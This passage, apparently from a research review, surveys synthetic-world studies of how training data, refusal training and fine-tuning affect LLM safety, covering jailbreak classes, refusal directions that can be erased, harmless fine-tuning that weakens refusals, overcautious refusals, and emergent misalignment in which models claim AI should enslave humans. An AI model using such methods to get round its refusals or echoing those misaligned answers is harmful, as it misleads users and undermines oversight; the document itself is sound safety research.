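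Small models trained from random weights have the same difficulty. Allen-Zhu and Li found that their biography models could not retrieve a person's name from their attributes, even with 50 times as much data and 5.5 times as many parameters. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that their models needed practice at producing the missing entity, and this held for all three datasets where they tested it. Even the successful models seemed to store the two directions of a fact as separate entries.

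Two newer studies found exceptions. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained 27 models on 1,000 invented families. For half the families, the text named everyone's sons and daughters but nobody's father or mother. Whether the models could fill in the missing parents depended on weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small during training. Every model with weight decay below 1.0 failed. At higher settings, some models answered almost perfectly, while others that differed only in their random starting point still failed.

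Li and colleagues set weight decay to 0, a setting at which all of Kim and colleagues' models failed. The family models also had an easier task, since a shared family name narrowed the choice to ten people, while the MedSafetyWorld models had to choose among 10,000 compounds.

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead changed the training text, adding sentences that connect a name to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". Fine-tuning a pretrained model with one billion parameters on such sentences raised its success on reverse questions from near zero to as much as 50%, without training it on any reversed facts.

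Ma and colleagues also proved a version of this for a one-layer model. In their setup, each *a* is paired with one *b*, and the training text gives only the direction from *a* to *b*. When asked which *a* belongs to a given *b*, the trained model gives every *a* the same score. This happens because training tends towards the simplest set of weights that fits the data (in the proof, the weight matrix with the smallest nuclear norm), and the simplest weights that fit only the forward facts contain no information about the reverse. The identity sentences force the model to connect each name to itself, and the simplest weights that do this and also fit the forward facts score the correct *a* above the others. The proof assumes that the model represents the forward and reverse relations as exact opposites.

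Some MedSafetyWorld templates might have a similar effect by repeating a name, although each name appears only once in each printed pretraining sample. Otherwise the setup resembles the ones that failed. It used next-token prediction without weight decay, and the model had plenty of practice at reversing other facts. Each fact appeared in 1,400 wordings, far more than in Berglund and colleagues' data, but no other study suggests that repetition in one direction is enough.

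The test also makes sense only if reversal is a valid inference. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names in a sentence doesn't always produce a statement that follows from the original. In MedSafetyWorld it does, because "can come from" is defined as the inverse of "leads to".

### Out-of-context reasoning

Models can draw some conclusions from facts that appear only in their training data, an ability known as out-of-context reasoning. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces the idea to a 2023 experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on descriptions of an invented chatbot called "Pangolin", including the fact that it speaks German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training data only described this behaviour.

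*Connecting the Dots*, the 2024 study in which GPT-3.5 worked out that "City 50337" was Paris, also included a test closer to MedSafetyWorld. After researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on inputs and outputs of hidden mathematical functions, the model could define some of the functions and compute their inverses, which resembles working back from an outcome to its cause. But a function follows a rule, so a model that has worked out that a function adds 14 can subtract 14 from any output. In MedSafetyWorld, a program assigned the outcomes at random, so there is no such rule and a model has to recover each cause separately.

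*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested whether models can infer the most likely explanation for an observation, which a harmful MedSafetyWorld question also requires. Two OpenAI models were fine-tuned on descriptions of Pangolin and two other invented chatbots, then shown replies typical of one of the chatbots. GPT-4o, the larger model, could often identify Pangolin from replies in German. It struggled to identify the other two, one of which used mostly words beginning with vowels, and GPT-4o mini struggled with all three.

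This work makes it plausible that large pretrained models can infer something dangerous from harmless text. It gives little reason to expect the same from a 135-million-parameter model trained only on invented pharmacology, because in both studies the larger model did better and the results depended on skills the models had learned from natural text.

### Did the safe text already contain the answers?

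Filtering may have left the answers in the co-occurrence sentences, which mention a compound and an outcome together. An average single edge has roughly 560 of these sentences. If half of them put the outcome first, the training data would contain about 280 sentences per edge that name an unsafe outcome and then one of its causes.

This would fit the evidence on reversal well, because the model would get the practice that other models lacked. Li and colleagues may have deleted such sentences during filtering, but they do not mention doing so.

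Filtering-plus removes both the forward sentences and the co-occurrence sentences, so it can't show which of them the unsafe answers come from. A sixth treatment could test this by deleting only the co-occurrence sentences about unsafe outcomes. If the ASR stayed near 30%, the model would be reversing forward facts, which would be an important exception to the reversal curse. If the ASR fell to almost zero, the answers must have come from the co-occurrence sentences. The second result seems more likely, because other models have consistently failed to reverse facts.

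Filtering would still have failed in that case, because the filter applied an exact rule without error and still left text from which an attacker could get harmful answers. A filter for web text faces the same problem, since a sentence can mention a chemical and an injury without being an instruction. But the filter's definition of harmful text would have been too narrow, and a broader filter might work. Inference from harmless facts would be harder to prevent, because a developer would have to remove the harmless facts too.

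### Reversing facts or joining them

The two-hop world has no co-occurrence sentences, so they can't explain its 64.20% ASR. A harmful question in this world asks the model to go from an unsafe outcome to two changes in the body (the mediators), and from those to two compounds.

Li and colleagues' description and their table of settings differ on whether the text goes from unsafe outcomes to mediators, so it is unclear whether the model only has to join two facts or has to reverse one first. A reversal here would be the best evidence of reversal in the experiment, because there are no co-occurrence sentences to help the model.

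The 64.20% comes from the model trained on reflections only during fine-tuning. Li and colleagues do not say whether they filtered its pretraining text. If they did not, the model could have recalled harmful sentences from it. They give no two-hop results for filtering or rewriting alone.

In their abstract on the ICML 2026 website, Li and colleagues write that models may "compose" harmless knowledge into unsafe behaviour, but they use "generalize" in the full paper's abstract. "Compose" fits the two-hop world but not the single-hop results that the paper emphasises, where each answer depends on one edge.

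Models struggle to combine facts from memory when they have to answer immediately. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small model on individual facts and on some two-step questions. The model could answer new two-step questions if the second fact had been the second step in a training question. If it had seen that fact only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance, however long they trained it. Their explanation is that the model's later layers had learned to output an answer that earlier layers had found, rather than to look up another fact.

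Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that a standard model trained to predict every token answered almost no two-step questions when the entity linking the two steps had not appeared in such questions during training. Scale helps only partly, since Allen-Zhu's models with 8 billion parameters got about 50% on a very simple two-step question where guessing would give 33.3%, and most of this gain over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first.

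*ImplicitHop* (2026) tested much larger models, including DeepSeek and Kimi, with their written reasoning switched off. The models correctly answered 37–64% of two-step questions from memory, although they knew every fact involved. With the facts in the prompt, they got at least 94% right on questions of up to three steps.

The MedSafetyWorld models can answer in steps, because their two-hop training examples give the mediators before the final answer. A model can recall the mediators from the outcome, write them down, and then recall which compounds cause them. Each step is ordinary recall if the text contains it in that direction. A high ASR would therefore be unsurprising if the outcome-to-mediator sentences remain, but it would still show a realistic danger, since many current models write out their reasoning.

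### What the harmless fine-tuning taught

After further training on 5,000 harmless examples, the filtering model had an ASR of 43.20% and the rewriting model had an ASR of 62.00%. Li and colleagues describe these examples in two different ways, and the interpretation of the result depends on which description is right.

If the training examples were reverse questions with safe answers, training on them might have made the model better at finding compounds. Part of the attack success rate (ASR) could then reflect this new skill rather than weaker refusals. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models could look for data of this kind.

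If they were forward questions about pairs of compounds, the 43.20% would show what the model could already do after its original training, and the model would have stopped refusing because of training on data that no reasonable screening would reject.

The reflection model's 2.20% depends on whether Li and colleagues mixed some of the model's original fine-tuning data into the attacker's data. They mixed in a very small amount as a defence in their experiments on web text, but they do not say whether they did the same in MedSafetyWorld.

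## Grammar worlds for studying refusal

Li and colleagues' attack success rates measure how often a model refuses, but not what refusal training changes inside it. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, July 2024) studies those changes in an invented world. The world contains only strings of meaningless symbols and operations that a model can apply to them, with no drugs, people or facts. Some combinations of string and operation are off limits.

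Jain and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks work because the model processes them like safe requests. Their experiments support a narrow version of this claim, but later research on larger models has partly contradicted the broader version.

### Strings and operations

A request such as "design a bicycle" has two parts, a task ("design") and something to perform it on ("bicycle"). Jain and colleagues call these the operator and the operand. In their world, operands are strings from a context-free grammar, as in Part 1 of *Physics of Language Models*. The grammar is probabilistic, which means that each replacement rule has its own probability. "Context-free" means that a rule applies to a symbol whatever stands next to it. Three rules are enough for a small example:

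1. S becomes N N, always.
2. N becomes a b, with probability 0.7.
3. N becomes c, with probability 0.3.

A program that starts with S replaces it with N N, then replaces each N independently. It produces "a b a b" 49% of the time, "a b c" and "c a b" 21% of the time each, and "c c" 9% of the time. The replacements form a tree, with S at the top and the finished string along the bottom. The grammars in the experiment have trees six levels deep and produce operands of 15 to 25 symbols.

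An operator is a one-to-one mapping that gives each symbol a replacement, possibly the symbol itself, and never gives two symbols the same replacement. Suppose one operator turns a into b, b into c and c into a, and another swaps a and b. The first turns "a b c" into "b c a", and the second turns that into "a c b". Each request names two of the 12 operators and supplies an operand, and the correct answer is the result of applying both operators to the operand.

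A model could learn these mappings one symbol at a time and ignore the rest of the string. To prevent this, Jain and colleagues used four grammars and gave the same operator name a different mapping in each, so the model has to infer the grammar from the surrounding symbols.

### A safety rule about combinations

Whether a request is safe depends on both its operator and its operand. "Design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a bicycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are safe. To imitate this, Jain and colleagues divided the symbols on the third level of the grammar's tree into two groups, safe-dominant and unsafe-dominant. Each operand in the safety training is generated from one of these symbols, which works somewhat like a topic. Eight of the ten operators are safe with a safe-dominant operand, and two are safe with an unsafe-dominant one.

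The sets overlap in such a way that the operators fall into three groups, plus two that Jain and colleagues left out of safety training:

| Operators | With a safe-dominant operand | With an unsafe-dominant operand |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Safe | Safe |
| Six | Safe | Unsafe |
| Two | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Two held out | Not in safety training | Not in safety training |

"Design" would belong to the group of six, while "destroy" would be more like the two that are unsafe with everything.

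Each request has two operators, so the formal rule covers both. Let U(A) be the two operators that are unsafe with safe-dominant operands, and U(B) the eight that are unsafe with unsafe-dominant operands. A request with operators f and g is unsafe if its operand is safe-dominant and both operators are in U(A), or if its operand is unsafe-dominant and both are in U(B). It is safe if both operators are safe with its type of operand.

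This leaves requests with one safe and one unsafe operator without a label, although about a third of randomly drawn operator pairs would be of this kind. Jain and colleagues use such requests as attacks.

The right response to an unsafe request is the null token, repeated for the full length of the answer. This single symbol stands for the phrases chat models use to refuse, which vary little from one request to the next.

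### Three ways to teach refusal

The models have about three million parameters, far fewer than the models trained on MedSafetyWorld. Jain and colleagues combined pretraining and instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns to carry out requests, into one run of 100,000 steps. The models mostly learned to predict the next symbol of an operand early in the run, and mostly to produce the answers later. By the end they followed unsafe requests as readily as safe ones.

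Safety training took another 10,000 steps and used only one of the four grammars. Each request came with a preferred response and a rejected one. For a safe request, the preferred response is the correct string and the rejected one is the null token. For an unsafe request it is the other way round. Jain and colleagues compared three methods:

- Supervised safety fine-tuning trains the model on the preferred response and ignores the rejected one.
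- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both. It pushes the model to make the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely than they were before safety training.
- Unlearning minimises L(preferred) − γL(rejected), where L is the model's prediction error on a response and γ is a small weight, so the model gets better at one response and deliberately worse at the other.

Jain and colleagues adjusted the settings of DPO and unlearning until the models got close to 100% on both safe and unsafe requests. All three methods would therefore look about equally safe on an ordinary test.

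### Attacks as changes to the grammar

Jain and colleagues took two classes of attack from a 2023 taxonomy of jailbreaks. The first is competing objectives, where a request creates a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. They built two versions of this attack. One pairs a safe operator with an unsafe one. The other generates the operand from a symbol higher up the tree, so that one string contains both safe-dominant and unsafe-dominant material.

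The second class, mismatched generalisation, exploits abilities that a model's safety training does not cover. For example, a model may read many languages but have learned to refuse mostly in English. The two held-out operators represent the other languages. Each performs the same mapping as one of the ten operators in the safety data, but its name never appears there.

Jain and colleagues also tested learned perturbations. An algorithm adds lists of numbers to the input and adjusts them to make the forbidden answer more likely. These perturbations don't correspond to any symbol in the grammar.

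The next table gives the share of output symbols that match the correct mapping, for models trained at the higher of two learning rates. In every column except the first, a high score means that the model did what it should have refused to do.

| Safety training | Safe requests | Plain unsafe requests | Mixed operators | Mixed operand | Held-out operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 99.9% | 51.6% | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |
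| DPO | 98.6% | 11.8% | 31.5% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Unlearning | 99.8% | 5.0% | 27.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% |

Jain and colleagues treat these scores as attack success rates (ASRs), so the DPO model's ASR ranges from 31.5% to 97.2% depending on the attack. But the scores count symbols rather than requests, and those for plain unsafe requests seem to conflict with a separate measure, on which all three models produced the null token at least 99.6% of the time. That measure suggests the supervised model nearly always refuses such requests, while its score suggests it complies half the time.

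Both figures could be right if the scoring program gave the model the correct earlier symbols of the answer before testing each new one, which is a common way to compute accuracy. The test would then resemble a prefilling attack, and the scores would overstate how often the model complies unaided. Jain and colleagues' formula does not show whether the program did this. Either way, the DPO model scored 11.8% with no attack, so mixing the operators added only about 20 percentage points.

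Stronger safety training did not help against every attack. The DPO model trained at the lower learning rate scored 56.1% on mixed operators, much worse than the 31.5% in the table, but it did slightly better on mixed operands (93.5%) and held-out operators (93.6%). Stronger training seems to have made refusal more reliable near the training examples without extending it much beyond them.

The held-out operators provide the cleanest test because each does exactly what its twin does. If a model refuses one and obeys the other, it has learned to refuse based on the operator's name rather than the operation. Requests with mixed operators or mixed operands have no label under the safety rule, and the safety data presumably contained none, so those attacks partly measure how a model handles cases the rule doesn't cover.

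Large models have a milder form of this weakness. *Mood Matters* (2026) changed the grammatical form of harmful requests but kept their meaning, and tested 16 models from eight families. The form each model handled worst raised its ASR over ten attempts, by 15% in the most robust model and 71% in the least robust. In three families, the larger model was more affected than the smaller one.

The grammar world probably exaggerates the problem. A model trained on web text can learn from translations and paraphrases which expressions mean the same thing, whereas the grammar model could learn that two operator names are equivalent only by comparing their outputs.

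### What safety training changes inside the model

Each layer of a model passes a long list of numbers, called an activation, to the next. Jain and colleagues computed the average activation for safe requests and the average for unsafe ones. They then scored each request by taking its activation's distance from the unsafe average and subtracting its distance from the safe one. An activation 5 units from the unsafe average and 2 from the safe one scores 5 − 2 = 3. A positive score means the activation is closer to the safe average.

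After safety training, activations for safe and unsafe requests formed separate clusters, most clearly in the later layers. The clusters were further apart after DPO or unlearning than after supervised training. An algorithm that sorted the activations into two groups without labels found much the same division in the later layers.

The next step was to find what had separated them. Jain and colleagues had saved the model from just before safety training, so they could subtract its weights from the final ones. If W is a layer's weight matrix before safety training and ΔW is the change, then for an incoming activation a the layer now computes

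(W + ΔW)a = Wa + ΔWa.

The first term is what the layer computed before safety training, and the second is what the training added. The second term was close to zero for safe requests but much larger for unsafe ones, where it pointed mostly in directions that W alone could hardly produce.

The shape of the clusters changed too. In the last layer of a DPO model, a single direction accounted for 62% of the total variance among unsafe requests, compared with 12% among safe ones. (This share is the largest singular value of the covariance matrix divided by the sum of its singular values, which equals the total variance.) The difference may simply be because every unsafe request had the same answer, a row of null tokens, while each safe request had its own.

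Jain and colleagues also tested whether ΔW causes refusal. They replaced it with αΔW and varied α from 0, which restores the old model, to 1.5, which exaggerates the change. As α rose, the clusters moved further apart. For the supervised model, values above 1 made attacks less successful and did little harm to its handling of safe requests, so training had changed the weights in a useful direction but not by enough. The DPO and unlearning models did not benefit in this way.

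### Why successful attacks get through

When an attack succeeded, the added term ΔWa was about as small as it is for a safe request, so the layer computed almost exactly what it had before safety training, when the model obeyed every request. Stronger attacks produced activations closer to those of safe requests. Jain and colleagues found the same pattern with learned perturbations, whose strength they could increase step by step.

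This explains how refusal fails in these models, but it is weaker evidence about what they detect. Jain and colleagues analysed only the attacks that worked, and they took many of their measurements at the last symbol of the operand, from which the model predicts the first symbol of its answer. An activation there may reflect the answer the model is about to give rather than a classification of the request as safe. The safety data doesn't separate these two possibilities, because the model learned to answer every safe request and refuse every unsafe one.

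Larger models can represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that activations at the end of the user's instruction clustered by whether the request was harmful, while activations at the end of the formatting text that follows every instruction clustered by whether the model would refuse. Strengthening the harmfulness signal made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, whereas strengthening the refusal signal tended to produce refusals without changing that judgement. According to the paper's project page, some jailbreaks reduce the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact, so the model still represents the request as harmful.

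Several studies from 2026 also found that jailbreaks do not simply blend in with harmless requests:

- In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), a small classifier could reliably tell jailbreak prompts from benign ones using activations from early layers.
- In the small language models of *GUARD-SLM* (2026), optimised jailbreaks generally lay further from benign prompts than plain harmful requests did.
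- In models that process both images and text, *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reports that successful jailbreaks formed a tight cluster of their own, away from both benign and refused inputs.
- In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026), successful jailbreaks resembled harmless requests in an early layer but harmful ones by layer 15.

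*TERM* (November 2026) examined an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found that some families of jailbreak overlapped with benign inputs while others formed separate groups. It also cautions that two-dimensional plots of activations, which much of this work relies on, give only a qualitative impression.

These findings rule out the idea that successful jailbreaks are generally indistinguishable from safe requests inside the model, but jailbreaks could still work by failing to trigger the component that produces refusal. Many of the prompts in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* involve role-play, and a classifier could recognise that style without detecting any harm. The late-layer result is the hardest to reconcile with the grammar models, where successful attacks stayed close to safe requests in the deep layers.

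### One direction or several

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), published a month before Jain and colleagues' work, reported something similar to the 62% direction in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing one direction from a model's activations largely stopped it from refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. These models word their refusals in various ways, so a dominant direction is not merely a product of the null token.

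Refusal may depend on more than one direction, however. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found several directions that affect refusal independently of one another, though those found later were less effective. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 categories of prompt, including harmful requests, requests with missing information and requests beyond the model's abilities. The directions for different categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, for both harmful and harmless prompts. The directions differed in how they made the model refuse, such as by citing a policy or asking for the missing details. The grammar world could not have revealed this difference,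 because a model there can refuse only with a null token.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) pose a more direct challenge in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They looked for a part of the weights or activations that deals specifically with safety. In five Llama and Qwen models, they found the main directions in which safety training had changed the weights. They then trained the models further, on maths problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new weight change that lay along those directions. This preserved more of both the maths skill and the harmful behaviour than keeping a random part did. Removing those directions instead reduced usefulness and harmfulness together. The activations for harmful and harmless prompts also spanned largely overlapping sets of directions.

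The two papers disagree less than they seem to, and both could be right. Jain and colleagues asked which requests activate the change that safety training made, while Ponkshe and colleagues mostly asked whether later training reuses the same directions. Separate clusters are also possible when the sets of directions overlap, since two groups of points can vary in the same directions and still have different centres. But the grammar models had only one new thing to learn, which was when to produce the null token. Safety training changes much more in a commercial model, so the change is probably not as neatly confined to unsafe requests.

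An experiment in another small invented world suggests that the neatness also depends on pretraining. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer models to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the examples in the prompt. They then taught each model to give a refusal token for one task but not the other. Some models had trained on both tasks equally from the start, while others had begun with 90% of one task and gradually moved to an even mix.

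All 100 of the models with the uneven start learned both tasks, compared with 22 of the 100 others. Those 22 also refused the permitted task much more often, especially early in refusal training. This was because both of their tasks depended on the second attention layer, which moves information between positions in the string. Disabling that layer cut their accuracy to about 52% on one task and 43% on the other. In the models with the uneven start, disabling it reduced accuracy to 2% on one task and left it at 99% on the other. Refusal training built on whatever components already performed the task, so where the two tasks shared a component, training the model to refuse one interfered with the other.

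The grammar models practised all their operators in the same period, so one might expect similar interference. Their near-perfect scores on safe requests don't rule this out, because Jain and colleagues measured those scores at the end of safety training.

### Exact comparisons and simple refusals

Much of this analysis would have been harder with natural text. Jain and colleagues could turn an unsafe request into an attack by changing one part of it, then compare the activations of the two versions. They knew that the held-out operators were absent from the safety data and did exactly the same thing as their twins, whereas a translated request may differ subtly in meaning or resemble something in the training data. They also had the model from just before safety training. Meta had not released a version of Llama 2 with instruction tuning but no safety training, so when they repeated parts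 of the analysis on Llama 2, they had to compare the chat model with the pretrained one, which mixes the effects of instruction tuning and safety training.

This precision requires a very simple idea of refusal. The grammar model can either carry out the whole request or return null tokens, while a chat model can also explain a danger in general terms or help with the harmless part of a request. Some developers now train models to give these partly helpful answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares OpenAI's o3, which learned to refuse, with GPT-5 Thinking, which learned to keep its answer safe while helping where it can. The grammar world has no equivalent of a partly helpful answer, so it can't show whether this kind of training relies on the same mechanism as refusal training.

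The grammar models also don't reason in writing before they answer. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, studied one reasoning model with 8 billion parameters and found that its refusals depended on its written reasoning as well as its activations. Changing the activations overturned far more refusals when the model could also rewrite its reasoning. A change in one layer's weights therefore can't fully explain refusal in such a model.

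Like the privacy rule for invented biographies, the fixed rule doesn't depend on who is asking or why. It also defines harm by what the model is permitted to do rather than by what it knows. The model needs the same mappings for safe requests, so no filter could remove the forbidden ability without also removing a permitted one. Because the operand is always in the prompt, the model never has to combine remembered facts to reach a forbidden answer, as it may have to in MedSafetyWorld.

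## Worlds where misalignment is a chosen label or a broken rule

The grammar world imitated a refusal policy, with forbidden requests and a symbol for declining them. Two studies from 2026 drop this resemblance to real safety. In one, the "misaligned" answer is one of two valid answers, and in the other it is a sentence that breaks an invented rule, such as one about which pets go with which jobs. Researchers can use these worlds to test how far a behaviour spreads beyond its training data, and whether later training can suppress it without affecting anything else. Neither world contains anything that could be harmed, so these tests can't show whether the behaviour is harmful.

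### Emergent misalignment

The first study imitates emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task starts to misbehave on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. On questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never did. The figure for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

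This differs from a jailbreak, because the insecure-code models typically still refused explicit harmful requests, and models fine-tuned to stop refusing did not become broadly misaligned. The same code also did not have this effect when the user in the training examples openly asked for insecure code, for example for educational purposes. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers, and not just their content, affects how the model behaves after training.

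Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Several groups have produced it by training models on bad medical, financial or legal advice. But Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggests it may partly reflect surface features of the training data and the choice of evaluation. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment appears late, once the model has nearly mastered the narrow task, so stopping training early can often prevent it. Betley and colleagues had concluded from their own training runs that stopping early would not be enough.

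The cause is disputed too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found a direction in GPT-4o's activations that seemed to represent a toxic character. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. On this account, narrow training brings out a toxic character that the model could already play.

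Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject that explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, they measured how far each test prompt lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. The further away a prompt was, the less misaligned the fine-tuned model's response tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Prompting a model to play an evil character produced no such pattern. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, also cut misalignment by about half on average, although the content stayed the same.

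Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that each explanation is based on a different combination of data, models and training, so nobody can yet test the explanations against one another. They also criticise the usual measure, a single percentage of answers that another language model scores as misaligned. This percentage can fail to distinguish a damaged model from a malicious one, and two models with almost the same percentage can misbehave in different ways.

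An invented world avoids much of the measurement problem, since a program can check every answer exactly. It also has no characters or intentions, so any spread there must have another cause.

### One walk, two valid answers

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built such a world to separate a prompt's domain (what it is about) from its task (what the model has to do). For example, a request to summarise a medical leaflet shares its domain with a request for medical advice and its task with a request to summarise a bank letter.

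The smallest unit in this world is a step, which stands for one idea in a prompt, such as a symptom. The first of the two versions, World 1, has 48 steps. Each step has its own small context-free grammar, which turns it into a string of two to five symbols. The model receives this string instead of the step itself. The same step can produce different strings, much as people word the same idea in different ways.

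A domain has 16 steps and a graph showing which steps can follow which, with a probability for each connection. To write a prompt, the program takes a random walk of three to six steps through the graph, turns each step into symbols, and puts a task label in front.

A task is a rule for picking the answer from the walk. Every rule has two versions, and Askin and colleagues named one "aligned" and the other "misaligned". Neither version is more correct or safer. In the first-or-last task, for example, the aligned answer is the last step of the walk and the misaligned answer is the first. The program writes the answer with a new string for the chosen step, so the model has to recognise which step the symbols represent.

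Askin and colleagues pretrained a model the size of GPT-2 small on all 30 combinations of five domains and six tasks, with aligned answers in 40% of the examples and misaligned answers in the other 60%. They then aligned the model by fine-tuning it on aligned answers in all 30 combinations. Finally, they misaligned it with ten small updates, using only 160 examples from one task in one domain.

The table below applies the six rules to a walk through steps 9, 4, 31, 17 and 22. The last column gives the percentage-point rise in misaligned answers after the model trained on 160 misaligned examples of the first task. The ranges cover all five domains, and the fourth and fifth tasks share one range.

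| Task | Aligned answer | Misaligned answer | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique or repeated (trained) | First step that occurs once: 9 | First repeated step, but there is none, so the last step: 22 | 84–93 |
| Most or least frequent | Most frequent step (a tie here) | Least frequent step (a tie here) | 59–78 |
| First or last | Last step: 22 | First step: 9 | 28–39 |
| Second or penultimate | Second and last steps: 4, 22 | Penultimate and first steps: 17, 9 | 11–21 |
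| Extremes or middle | First and last steps: 9, 22 | Middle step: 31 | 11–21 |
| Majority or minority | Step that fills over half the walk, but there is none, so the last step: 22 | First step: 9 | About 0 |

The model's answers almost always matched one of the two versions, so the training changed its choices without damaging its ability to do the tasks.

In the trained task, the rise was similar in all five domains, including one that shares almost nothing with the training domain. This is ordinary generalisation, in which a model learns a new rule for a task and applies it to new material. The other rows come closer to emergent misalignment, because the model changed its answers in tasks that the 160 examples did not contain.

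The first-or-last row suggests that the model learned something more abstract than a habit of answering with the last step. By a rough estimate, two thirds of walks never visit a step twice. In those walks, the last step is the misaligned answer to the trained task but the aligned answer to the first-or-last task, so a model with only that habit would have stayed aligned there. Instead, the model's misaligned answers rose by 28–39 points, as if it had partly switched to the other version of the rule.

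The majority row is harder to explain because the task has practically the same answers as the first-or-last task, yet the model changed its behaviour substantially in one and hardly at all in the other. The answers nearly match because a domain's graph never connects a step to itself, so a step can fill more than half of a walk only by coming first, last and at every second place in between. The aligned answer is therefore always the last step, and the misaligned answer is nearly always the first.

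Askin and colleagues attribute the weak spread to the majority rule's different structure. The rule is written differently, but if the program matches their description, the model can solve both tasks in the same way. In that case, the spread must depend on something besides the answers, perhaps on how the model came to represent each task during pretraining.

### What the spread follows

The other version, World 2, tests similarity more directly because Askin and colleagues fixed the similarity in advance. Four of its tasks divide the world's 64 steps into two halves, each in a different way. The aligned answer is the first step in the walk that belongs to one half, and the misaligned answer is the first that belongs to the other.

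Askin and colleagues misaligned the model on one of these tasks in one domain, then tested it on all four tasks in that domain and in three progressively less similar domains. Misalignment spread more between similar tasks and between similar domains, but task similarity mattered more. The spread remained substantial when only the domain changed, but dropped sharply when the task changed, even between similar domains. They found the same pattern in natural-language prompts about medicine, finance and sport.

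Some of that drop is built into the scoring. The least similar task shares half of its division with the trained one, as much as two random divisions would. If the model answered it exactly as it learned to answer the trained task, about half of its answers would not count as misaligned. The result is therefore good evidence that a change in a task carries over to new domains, but weaker evidence of how far it carries over to other tasks.

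Askin and colleagues also misaligned the World 1 model on each of the six tasks in turn. Misalignment spread further to other domains when the aligned model had been more accurate on the task. This pattern was weaker, but still present, when they measured spread relative to the misalignment in the training domain. They suggest that the model handles well-learned tasks with computations that all domains share, so a change made in one domain affects the rest. However, six tasks are a small sample, and none was very hard for the aligned model, which was at least 88% accurate on every combination.

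Pretraining data made a difference only for a hard task. In World 2, Askin and colleagues pretrained four models with different shares of misaligned answers, from 32.5% to 100%. They aligned all four, then misaligned each on the easiest task and, separately, on the hardest. They averaged the rate of misaligned answers over every other combination of domain and task:

| Task used for misalignment | Average rate elsewhere | Relative to the trained combination |
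|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 15–18% at every share | 27–31% |
| Hardest | Rises from about 7% to 15% | Rises from about 20% to 37% |

The second column matters because a model that became more misaligned on the trained combination might also have become more misaligned elsewhere. Dividing one rate by the other suggests that misalignment on the trained combination rose only slightly, from about 35% to 41%, while the rate elsewhere doubled. Askin and colleagues infer that a later change can spread widely only if the model saw the misaligned version of a hard task in pretraining.

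However, these raw rates include any misaligned answers the model already gave before the final stage. A model pretrained only on misaligned answers may keep more of them through alignment, which would raise the average without any spread. The flat result for the easiest task makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, since both tasks started from the same four aligned models. But there was only one model at each share, and none without misaligned pretraining data, so the experiment can't show what would happen if a developer filtered out all of that data.

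### A direction without a character

Askin and colleagues also induced misalignment by adding a single direction to the model's activations, as Wang and colleagues had done in GPT-4o. This reduced aligned answers from the aligned World 1 model from 96% to 23%. Subtracting the direction from the misaligned model's activations reduced misaligned answers only from 42% to 32%.

This world has no toxic character for the direction to represent, so finding such a direction in GPT-4o is, by itself, weak evidence that a persona causes emergent misalignment. But Wang and colleagues have other evidence. They interpreted the direction from the texts that activated it most, and some of their misaligned reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

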